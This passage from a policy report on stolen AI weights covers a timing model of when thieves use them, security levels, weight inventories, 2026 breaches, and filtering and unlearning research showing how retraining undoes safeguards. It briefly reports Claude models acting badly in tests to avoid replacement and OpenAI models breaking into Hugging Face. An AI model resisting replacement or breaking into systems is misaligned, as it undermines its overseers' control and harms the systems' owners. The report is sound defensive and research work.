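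They also consider cases where the stakes never change. A criminal selling stolen card details earns about the same every month, and a terrorist group bent on harm may see every month as equally good. An owner in this position should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. This agrees with the earlier judgement that criminals and terrorists would store a model mainly because they could not yet sell or run it.

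### A worked example

Suppose a state has stolen a model. Using it is worth 1 in an ordinary month and 100 in a crisis, such as a war. Each month has a 2% chance of a crisis. An unused copy has a 90% chance of still being useful a month later, so P = 0.9. Discounting makes little difference over a few months, so w = 1. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for stolen weights.

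First suppose that use is risky, with S = 0.3. If the thief waits for a crisis, then p = 0.02 and G = 100, and

V = 2 / [0.1 + 0.02 × 0.6] ≈ 17.9

The threshold is 0.6 × 17.9, or about 10.7. An ordinary month is worth only 1, so the thief waits. If he used the copy every month, he would gain 2.98 a month on average (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100) for as long as it lasted, and V would be 2.98 / 0.7, or about 4.3.

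Now suppose the thief can use the copy almost without risk, with S = 0.88. Using it every month gives V = 2.98 / 0.12, or about 24.8. The threshold is 0.02 × 24.8, or about 0.5. An ordinary month is worth more than that, so he starts using the copy at once.

Even when waiting is the thief's best choice, it usually fails. Let q be the chance that a crisis comes while the copy is still useful. The chance of a crisis this month is 0.02. If none comes, the copy has a 0.9 chance of staying useful, in which case the thief faces the same odds next month. So q = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.17. A thief who waits has about a 17% chance of ever using the copy in a crisis and otherwise gets nothing, but the prize is so large that waiting still has the higher average return.

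The result depends heavily on P:

| Persistence, P | Average useful life if unused | Threshold when S = 0.3 | Stealth above which he acts at once | Chance that a crisis comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 0.85 (he acts at once) | 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 4 months | 3.5 | 0.62 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10 months | 10.7 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 100 months | 58 | 0.98 | 67% |

The average life in the 0.75 row equals Epoch's four-month lag, and the 0.9 row fits a thief who took a model well before its release. The 0.99 row might fit a thief with a biological aim, if open models never gained the ability he wanted. But he would have no crisis to wait for if his stakes were the same every month.

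With these stakes, a rule of thumb is that the thief does better to act at once unless using the copy makes him more than about one and a half times as likely to lose it each month. At P = 0.9, he has a 10% chance each month of losing its value even if he does nothing, so waiting is better only if use would raise that chance above about 15%.

### How well the formula fits weights

Using a software flaw can destroy its value, because the victim may notice the attack and the software's maker can then fix the flaw for everyone. Stolen weights don't lose their value this way, because the developer can't patch the thief's copy. If the thief uses the model only inside his own buildings, for example to sort intercepted messages, S may be very close to P. Under the formula, he then does better by using the model early and quietly than by storing it.

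Using the model could be riskier than this for several reasons. If someone recognises the model from its output, the developer's government may retaliate. It might cut off the thief's supply of chips, or persuade a cloud company to close his account, leaving him with a copy that he can't run. The developer might also investigate, find the thief's hidden way into its systems and close it. These risks give the thief a reason to wait, and they are greater for conspicuous uses, such as a wave of cyberattacks, than for private ones.

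A single value of S can't describe a copy that has both quiet and conspicuous uses. Axelrod and Iliev assume that the owner either uses his resource in a given period or holds it back. A state could run a stolen model quietly every day and save the conspicuous uses for a war. The developer would see nothing for years and might then suffer a sudden attack. To the victims, the model would seem to have been dormant until then, although the thief had been using it and learning how to use it all along.

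In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that Axelrod and Iliev's original formula defines the stakes too vaguely to measure, and that in a polarised political climate every situation looks high-stakes. They also object that the formula treats each period's stakes as unrelated to the last, whereas real crises build up. They add that it leaves out losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been bugged. They warn that the formula may therefore encourage attackers to act "early and often".

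The last objection matters for weights, and the formula can include it. Suppose each month of use carries a 10% chance of retaliation that causes the thief a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 2. He should then act only if the stakes are at least 2 + w(P − S)V. In the example with S = 0.88, that raises the threshold from about 0.5 to about 2.4. The thief who would have started at once now waits for a crisis, even though his risk of losing the copy has not changed. A credible threat of retaliation could therefore delay misuse without preventing it, and could concentrate it in the months when it would do the most harm.

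Paulson and Griffin's own model adds up the attacker's gains from the chosen attack date onwards and subtracts the losses if the victim discovers the attack. They prove that when gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act either immediately or never. The everyday value of a stolen AI model shrinks in roughly this way, which is another reason to expect early use or none. Waiting can be better when the gains fluctuate. In their 10,000 simulated runs, the best time to act was usually the last period if the gains changed in small steps, and an early one if they changed in large steps. But Paulson and Griffin picked the best time in each run after seeing the whole run, which a real thief can't do.

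Both models also assume that persistence is constant. A stolen model is more likely to lose much of its value in a single day, when someone releases an equally good open model, because the thief might as well run that one, which nobody could trace to a theft. A thief who expects such a release next month has little to lose by acting now, so his threshold falls as the date approaches. Axios' report on GLM-5.3 shows that the date can be public two weeks ahead. If the formula is even roughly right, the weeks before a major open release are a time to watch for stolen models coming into use.

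### The evidence from hoarded cyber tools

There are no known cases of hoarded weights to test this on, but governments and criminals have hoarded software flaws for decades. Axelrod and Iliev apply their formula to several episodes, including the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, and its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour prompt use, which is apparently what its owners chose.

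In 2010, China halted exports of rare earths to Japan to win the release of a fishing captain. By the formula, this was a mistake, and China should have saved its near-monopoly on these minerals for something more important. The near-monopoly would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, but the halt prompted other countries to invest in their own production.

These cases are a weak test of the formula because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened, and when the outcome didn't fit, they blamed the decision rather than the formula. Paulson and Griffin explain the same episodes with a different model. The cases show that the formula is useful for describing such decisions, but they can't show that it predicts them.

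Better evidence on persistence comes from a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, who had data on more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws. The flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. That average corresponds to a monthly persistence of nearly 0.99, the bottom row of the table. About a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half, and about a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Stolen weights have a useful life closer to four or ten months, so their owner mostly can't wait for a crisis the way the owner of a typical flaw can.

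The Shadow Brokers leak is the nearest precedent for keeping stolen weights and misusing them later. In August 2016 a group of that name began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so someone may have held them for about three years, although a thief could also have taken an old archive more recently. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. The people behind WannaCry were apparently not the ones who had held the tools. Hidden stolen weights could become dangerous in the same way, through a leak or sale that the original thief had not planned.

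Two other cases support the prediction of early, quiet use. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using versions of the agency's tools since at least March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. In 2021, Check Point reported that a different Chinese group had copied an American exploit and used its version, which Check Point called "Jian", for years before Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017. Neither group seems to have saved its tools for a crisis, and outsiders took years to work out where both sets of tools had come from.

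Both groups may have captured the tools when the Americans used them. The comparison with weights fails here. An exploit has to reach the victim's computer to work, so the victim may be able to copy it. The victim of an attack planned with a stolen model sees only the attack, while the weights stay with the thief. Using a stolen model is therefore safer for the thief than using a stolen exploit, which is another reason to put S close to P.

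Stolen weights also lose their value more gradually than an unknown software flaw does. The flaw keeps its full value until someone else finds it, and may then quickly become worthless against anyone who installs the fix. Newer models overtake a stolen model at some tasks before others, and the stolen model can still find new flaws after defenders have fixed the old ones, so it may never become useless to its holder.

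A stolen model is also harder to keep ready than an exploit. A government can store an exploit for years and launch it from an ordinary computer within hours, if the target hasn't changed. A frontier model needs a large set of chips and people who have practised running it. A state that wanted its stolen model ready for a sudden crisis would have to keep those chips available, and leaving expensive chips idle for years would make little sense if it could use them to run the model in secret.

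## Protecting weights for as long as they can do harm

Someone can steal a model's weights for as long as the developer keeps them, including after it has stopped offering the model. Suppose a company retires a model in March 2026 but leaves the checkpoint on a server. Someone who copies the file in 2027 gets the same weights a thief would have got in March 2026, and may keep them until 2028 before using them. By then the product has been gone for about two years, and the people who knew where its files were may have left the company.

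The retirement date is therefore a poor guide to when a security team can relax. The weights need protection until stealing them would no longer add to the danger, which depends on what the model can do and whether anyone can already download something as good. The persistence figures from the worked example above show how widely this period can vary. At 0.9 a month, a checkpoint has about an 8% chance of still being useful to a thief after two years (0.9^24). At 0.99, which might fit a dangerous biological ability that open models never match, the chance is 79%. One model can have abilities of both kinds, and its weights should then be protected for as long as the longer-lasting one requires.

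Keeping more copies of the weights also raises the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen per year, independently of the others. A company with 20 copies then has an 18% chance of losing at least one within a year and a 45% chance within three years. With five copies, the chances are 5% and 14%. The thefts might not be independent, since a single intruder might reach several copies at once, but old copies that nobody needs still add risk for no benefit.

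### RAND's five security levels

RAND pairs each of its five classes of attacker with a security level that should stop it. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Weights stay inside the company; basic encryption; access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; a dedicated system for encryption keys; monitoring of copies across the network; reviews of suppliers' security |
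| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central storage on dedicated machines; interfaces that make copying harder; approval by more than one person for sensitive access; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage; encryption while the weights are in use; audits of all hardware; occasional integrity tests of employees; four independent layers |
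| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

RAND is most cautious in describing its highest security level, SL5. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

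Reducing the number of copies is an early step because a company can't guard a copy it has forgotten. RAND classes gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems as an SL2 measure and treats it as a precondition for many other controls. It also warns that a thief can bypass otherwise comprehensive security by taking a less protected copy.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Companies can partly avoid this dispute by having researchers use a model through a narrow interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

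Requiring approval from two people also makes a large staff less risky. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance of at least one leaker is almost two-thirds. The chance of at least two is about 26%, and they would still have to find each other and agree to act together.

A stolen file that was encrypted in storage is useless without its key, but a thief can keep it until a careless administrator or a second intrusion exposes the key. The company therefore has to guard the key for as long as it would guard the weights. The company can disable a stolen copy only while the thief lacks the key. It can make that copy permanently useless by re-encrypting the weights themselves under a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. Changing only the master key that protects the file's key may leave the file's key valid.

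A model normally has to be decrypted to run, which gives an intruder on that machine a chance to copy it. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

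### What the draft SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's outline of the top security level into requirements that a company could plan and build for. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

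The draft requires a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems that read the weights directly sit in separate "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the closed network. A hardware cap, explained in the section on detection, limits how much data can leave an enclave.

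The buildings follow rules for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors and a ban on wireless devices. Employees fall into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. At least one must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. Employees can remain bound by obligations after they leave the company, which helps against an insider who waits until then to use or sell a copy.

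Chips must decrypt the weights internally, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several operations that are individually permitted. Companies also have to inspect components and assess suppliers continuously. Long-distance links need two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

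The standard covers models that pass a capability threshold set by the company. This helps prevent delayed misuse, since a retired model can still be above the threshold. But some of the rules lead to new copies of the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves can't connect directly to one another, so any transfer too large for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. Someone has to record and guard each drive that carries weights between buildings, then erase it afterwards.

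Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the size of the cap or fully mapped the rules onto existing government standards. A later revision will probably add measures specific to AI systems that try to copy themselves out. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether self-certification of buildings gives real assurance. It is also unclear whether a company could train one model across several sites if it had to carry the large transfers by hand.

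### How to take stock of every copy

A company doesn't need SL5 to find out what it is storing. It can make a weight inventory as follows:

1. List every copy. The list should include the released model, all the checkpoints from training, compressed and customised versions, backups, transfer drives and copies held by partners. Searching storage systems for large files will turn up some that nobody remembers.
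2. Rate what each version could do in a thief's hands, assuming that he removes its refusals and gives it good tools. The rating should follow its most dangerous ability. An early checkpoint with no refusal training may need a high rating even if it never became a product.
3. Give each copy an owner, a named employee who has to justify keeping it. When the owner leaves, someone else takes over.
4. Choose what to do with it. Copies in regular use stay on guarded servers. Those that the company has reason to keep but rarely uses go onto encrypted, disconnected storage, with the keys held elsewhere. The company deletes the rest.
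5. Check that the decision took effect, including in backups and at partners, and repeat the exercise every few months. A strong open release may lower the protection an old model needs, while a new training technique may reveal that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought.

A company should keep its records about a model's weights even after it deletes the weights themselves. If a stolen copy turns up years later, investigators will want to know which checkpoint it matches, where the company stored that checkpoint and who could read it.

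Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the more capable model involved, an internal prototype never meant for release. It also encrypted the model and withdrew it from research access. These steps protect the prototype better than leaving it available to researchers, but OpenAI still has to guard it.

Partners' copies are harder to protect because the developer sees only part of what happens to them. A cloud company that serves a model may keep it on many machines and in backups, all managed by its own administrators. The contract should say who counts those copies and who confirms their deletion when the service ends. Deletion after a breach is too late for anything already stolen. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that the software company Notion deleted all its files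 at Fireworks the morning after hearing of the intrusion there, but the attackers had already obtained transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI.

### Reasons to preserve an old model

Deleting a checkpoint removes the risk that someone will steal it later, but some old models are worth keeping. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and that models might have morally relevant interests. Some Claude models had also acted badly in tests to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make retirement less threatening to them.

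Another reason for defenders to keep a copy of the original weights is that someone who finds a suspicious model in 2029 may need them to establish whether it came from a theft in 2026. Records of the original model's answers, or measurements of its weights, could partly replace the copy, but only if the company knew before deleting it which tests investigators would later want to run.

These reasons mostly support keeping one version of each important model, perhaps with a spare in a second location, but they don't support keeping every intermediate checkpoint on a research server. A developer could store the final version offline, delete the intermediate checkpoints unless a researcher makes a case for keeping them, and still meet a commitment like Anthropic's.

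Deletion looks better than preservation for a model with an unusually dangerous ability and little research value. A company that promises to preserve weights for its lifetime also commits to decades of security work, possibly through mergers, cost-cutting and changes of management. Bankruptcy would technically end the promise, but it could leave the drives holding the weights with creditors who don't know how to protect them.

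Deleting a file from one server is not enough if backups or cloud snapshots survive. Destroying the encryption key makes all encrypted copies unreadable at once, provided that no other copy of the key exists. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. This policy makes deletion reliable, but one mistake could make a company permanently lose a model it wants to keep.

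### Company commitments and the EU rule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework under which models with more dangerous capabilities should get stronger security. The companies revise these frameworks often, and the aims described here come from the 2025 versions.

Anthropic was the most specific about which attackers it aimed to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aims to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. In RAND's terms, the standard covers most of OC3 but not OC4.

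Google DeepMind recommended RAND's SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required strong security for models with "High" capability and listed controls such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits. It didn't link these controls to RAND's classes, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers they should stop.

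Google DeepMind's ordering of security levels makes sense for a race between laboratories, but less sense for delayed misuse. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders or well-resourced terrorist groups, so a thief who wanted a model for biological misuse would face weaker protection than one who wanted it for AI research, and would have longer to use it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits companies to protecting the weights of their most capable models until they release the weights for download or securely delete them. This duty continues even if a company withdraws a model from sale. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. Its measures include an internal registry of the devices and places where a company stores weights, which is much of the inventory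 described above. Each company chooses which attackers to defend against, but it has to consider insiders as well as outsiders without state backing.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. This is sensible in principle, but a model can be behind on average and still ahead at one dangerous task. If companies apply the exception using overall benchmark scores, they could stop protecting a model that a patient thief would want. Comparing each dangerous ability separately would avoid this.

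Because Anthropic has committed to preserving the models it releases, its EU duty to protect a released model can end only when it publishes the weights or the exception applies.

### What the 2026 breaches reached

The Fireworks breaches are the closest public test of how well AI companies protect weights. They were part of a wave of attacks. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a count by the security company Wiz of at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all the incidents.

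In the first Fireworks intrusion, which the company discovered on 6 October, someone used internal credentials to read stored settings that held customers' passwords and access keys. Fireworks later said this intrusion had affected "incomplete models".

A second intrusion followed within three weeks. According to Fireworks' notice of 9 November, which Greig reports, on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files.

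The compromised data seems to have included model weights. The Russian business magazine Инк, citing Fireworks, lists them along with datasets and billing information. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also includes them. Greig's summary is vaguer and refers to datasets and "other AI-related data". None of these reports identifies the models or establishes that the attackers kept a working copy. If, as seems likely, the weights belonged to customised open models, the loss matters to the customers concerned but gives little dangerous capability to anyone who can already download the originals.

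The incident still shows that partners can be a security risk. The attackers got in through a supplier's supplier and reached development machines, which often have looser controls than machines that serve customers. SL3 calls for keeping weights on dedicated machines and using suppliers whose security is as good as the company's own. It is also meant to stop criminal groups like the one investigators blamed for the first intrusion.

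Customers also had to wait to learn what had happened. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it occurred, according to Инк. UA.News reports that Notion first heard of unauthorised access on 2 November, when Fireworks believed it affected only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned of a possible leak of real customer records on 6 November and confirmed the list of compromised data on 8 November. A developer whose partner held a frontier model could likewise go about a week without knowing whether the weights had been stolen.

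Wiz also saw misuse delayed by several days in the wider wave. In two cases that Infobae describes, thieves tested stolen access keys with a single query within 30 minutes. They began using one key heavily on the fourth day, making about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key was used again after seven days, and one address then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The owners could still have revoked the keys before the heavy use began, which is impossible with stolen weights.

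The July break-in at Hugging Face seems to have reached less. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. For those models, tampering would have mattered more than copying, because anyone can already download them.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* also calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and proposes research into hardware-enforced protection of weights where existing secure chips are not enough.

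The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions, though that doesn't commit their companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will make less-resourced attackers more dangerous. If Nevo is right, an archived model may need better protection in 2029 than it did in 2026, even though it will be less impressive by then.

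RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defence could stop a leading state, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle the question. But the draft standard still leaves questions open about vetting, chips and distributed training, which is enough reason to doubt that any company will run a frontier model at full SL5 before the end of the decade without government help.

Retired models are a more promising place to start. Much of the difficulty of SL5 comes from having to use the weights, which requires thousands of chips, frequent software changes and sending answers out of the building all day. In its benchmark, RAND already puts weights that are not in production on a completely isolated network, and says more research is needed mainly to support models in service. A company can keep an archived checkpoint encrypted in a guarded room, with the keys elsewhere and two people present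 whenever anyone opens it. The company would still have to trust its staff and equipment makers, but it could put most of these protections in place now. They would do nothing about copies stolen while the model was still in service under weaker protection.

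## Limiting what a stolen copy can do

A developer can't add safeguards to a copy that someone has already stolen, so they have to be in place before the theft. The developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to resist changes, or encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips. Other people can reduce the harm a stolen model could do, for example by fixing software it might attack.

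### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. To keep the model from learning how to make a virus more dangerous, a developer can use software to score every document and remove the worst ones before training starts.

Unlike refusals, which an early checkpoint may not have, filtering from the start protects every checkpoint that someone might steal.

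For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. Filtering out the documents reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The evidence is weak because the unfiltered model knew so little that there wasn't much to remove. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether further training of the finished weights would bring the knowledge back.

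Chen and colleagues found that a filter can do well in tests but badly in use. Of their six kinds of classifier, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising sample documents. But when they added it as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents were too different from the samples, which were written by AI.

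O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help with weapons. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training. The stricter version, which used keywords alone, removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and its models did as well as models trained on unfiltered data on tests unrelated to biology.

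O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, roughly the length of 2,300 books. The models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and they accept that anyone able to do a little retraining could cheaply do much more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might stop a small terrorist group but not a state. A thief who keeps a copy for years also has that long to collect the data.

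Filtering did not stop models from doing well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring for a frontier model, which might be able to explain a difficult paper, or combine several, for someone who couldn't do so alone.

They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, hacking ability would be hard to filter out, because much of it is the same programming skill that customers pay for.

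### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Researchers who can't afford to train large models often use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th when they removed whole documents. The word-level filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

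The figure of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text that hardly mentions it. It doesn't measure resistance to a thief, who would retrain the model on medical text. Rathi and Radford also tested that kind of retraining and compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model forget a subject. Their word-level filter withstood 13 times as much retraining as RMU, but document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

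*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical documents. The largest model, with about a billion weights, had to be retrained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, or about 16 books, before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, less than one book. General ability hardly changed, though ability in biology fell slightly more than with filtering alone. Every model regained its ability to predict medical papers, and Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts of retraining small. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.01% of the model's original training data.

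A filtered model recovered after retraining on 0.1 million tokens in one experiment and still resisted retraining after 305 million in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. A model retrained on medical papers can get better at predicting them partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about dangerous biology, which is closer to what a thief would want to know. When the retraining ended, Glarou and Jaggi's model still did worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered.

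The models in these experiments were all far smaller than a frontier model. A frontier model also knows far more of the surrounding science, which might help it relearn or work out what is missing. There is some evidence of this from models that analyse proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering viral proteins out of the training data made a model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Further training on data the filter had allowed restored 63% of the lost performance on one set of tests and 33% on another that was less similar to the new training data.

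### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead confined knowledge of one subject to a small set of reserved weights that they could delete later. They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They updated only the reserved weights on biology articles, and switched those weights off for articles that were clearly about something else. After training, they deleted the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

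After the weights reserved for biology were deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. A strict data filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science did equally well. Reserving weights meant that general learning needed about 6% more computing. The method's main advantage is that it copes better with mistakes in labelling. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, articles that the classifier missed tend to change those weights too, so deleting the weights removes much of what the model learned from those articles.

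*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, gives the model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. A developer can turn each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with little loss of general ability.

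Labelling still matters, however. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, their model, with its modules removed, still contained as much knowledge of the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. They also tested retraining on only half a million tokens, and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the unwanted knowledge even in a filtered model.

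GRAM has a weakness against theft that filtering doesn't. A developer that serves virologists has to keep the virology module on its servers, and a thief who copies the complete model gets the module too. The modules are small (in one experiment, 49 million weights each in a model of about 800 million), so a developer could store them separately under tighter security. But the machines that serve trusted customers need both the modules and the rest of the model, and an intruder who reached those machines could take both.

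Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as preliminary research that the company has not used in any production model and may never use. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | Result of retraining | Cost to ordinary ability |
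|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Medium, exact size unpublished | Weapons of mass destruction | Not tested | No significant loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Dual-use biology | Still resisted after 305 million tokens | None found outside biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Recovered after 92 million tokens | About 6% more computing |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Withstood 13 times as much as RMU | Slight loss in biology |
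| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four specialist subjects | Resisted half a million tokens about as well as filtering | Small |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens | Very small overall, larger in biology |

### Safeguards added after pretraining

Filtering training data can't help with a model that already exists unless the developer trains it again from scratch. It would be far cheaper to alter the finished weights so that the model loses dangerous knowledge and resists relearning it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but most have done badly when other people tested them.

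RMU scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, models treated with RMU initially did worse on medical questions, in some cases, than models trained with Glarou and Jaggi's own method. But at every model size, the RMU models recovered their ability to predict medical papers after 150,000 to 170,000 tokens of further training. Roland and colleagues tested another forgetting method, MaxEnt, and found that a small amount of retraining undid most of its effect.

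O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing when it encounters harmful material, stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering couldn't do this. The effect of circuit breaking wore off quickly under retraining, though, even when the retraining text was harmless. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall results, but no combination worked when they retrained the model and also gave it the relevant documents.

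A third method, TAR, was designed specifically to resist retraining. It simulates retraining attacks while the developer is training the model, and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less successful. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it, partly because two other teams had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that retraining can consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred steps.

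The reason seems to be that these methods mostly hide knowledge without removing it. The model has already learned the subject, and a little retraining is enough to make it accessible again. (Some caution is needed about the exact figures, because most of these tests come from researchers who were promoting a different method and had less reason to get the best out of RMU or circuit breaking.)

There is little evidence about how well such safeguards work in leading models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most technical reports on frontier open-weight models include no tests of tampering. For tests that involve retraining a model before release, the only exception its authors know of is OpenAI's gpt-oss. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. It offers a common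 test with nine kinds of tampering.

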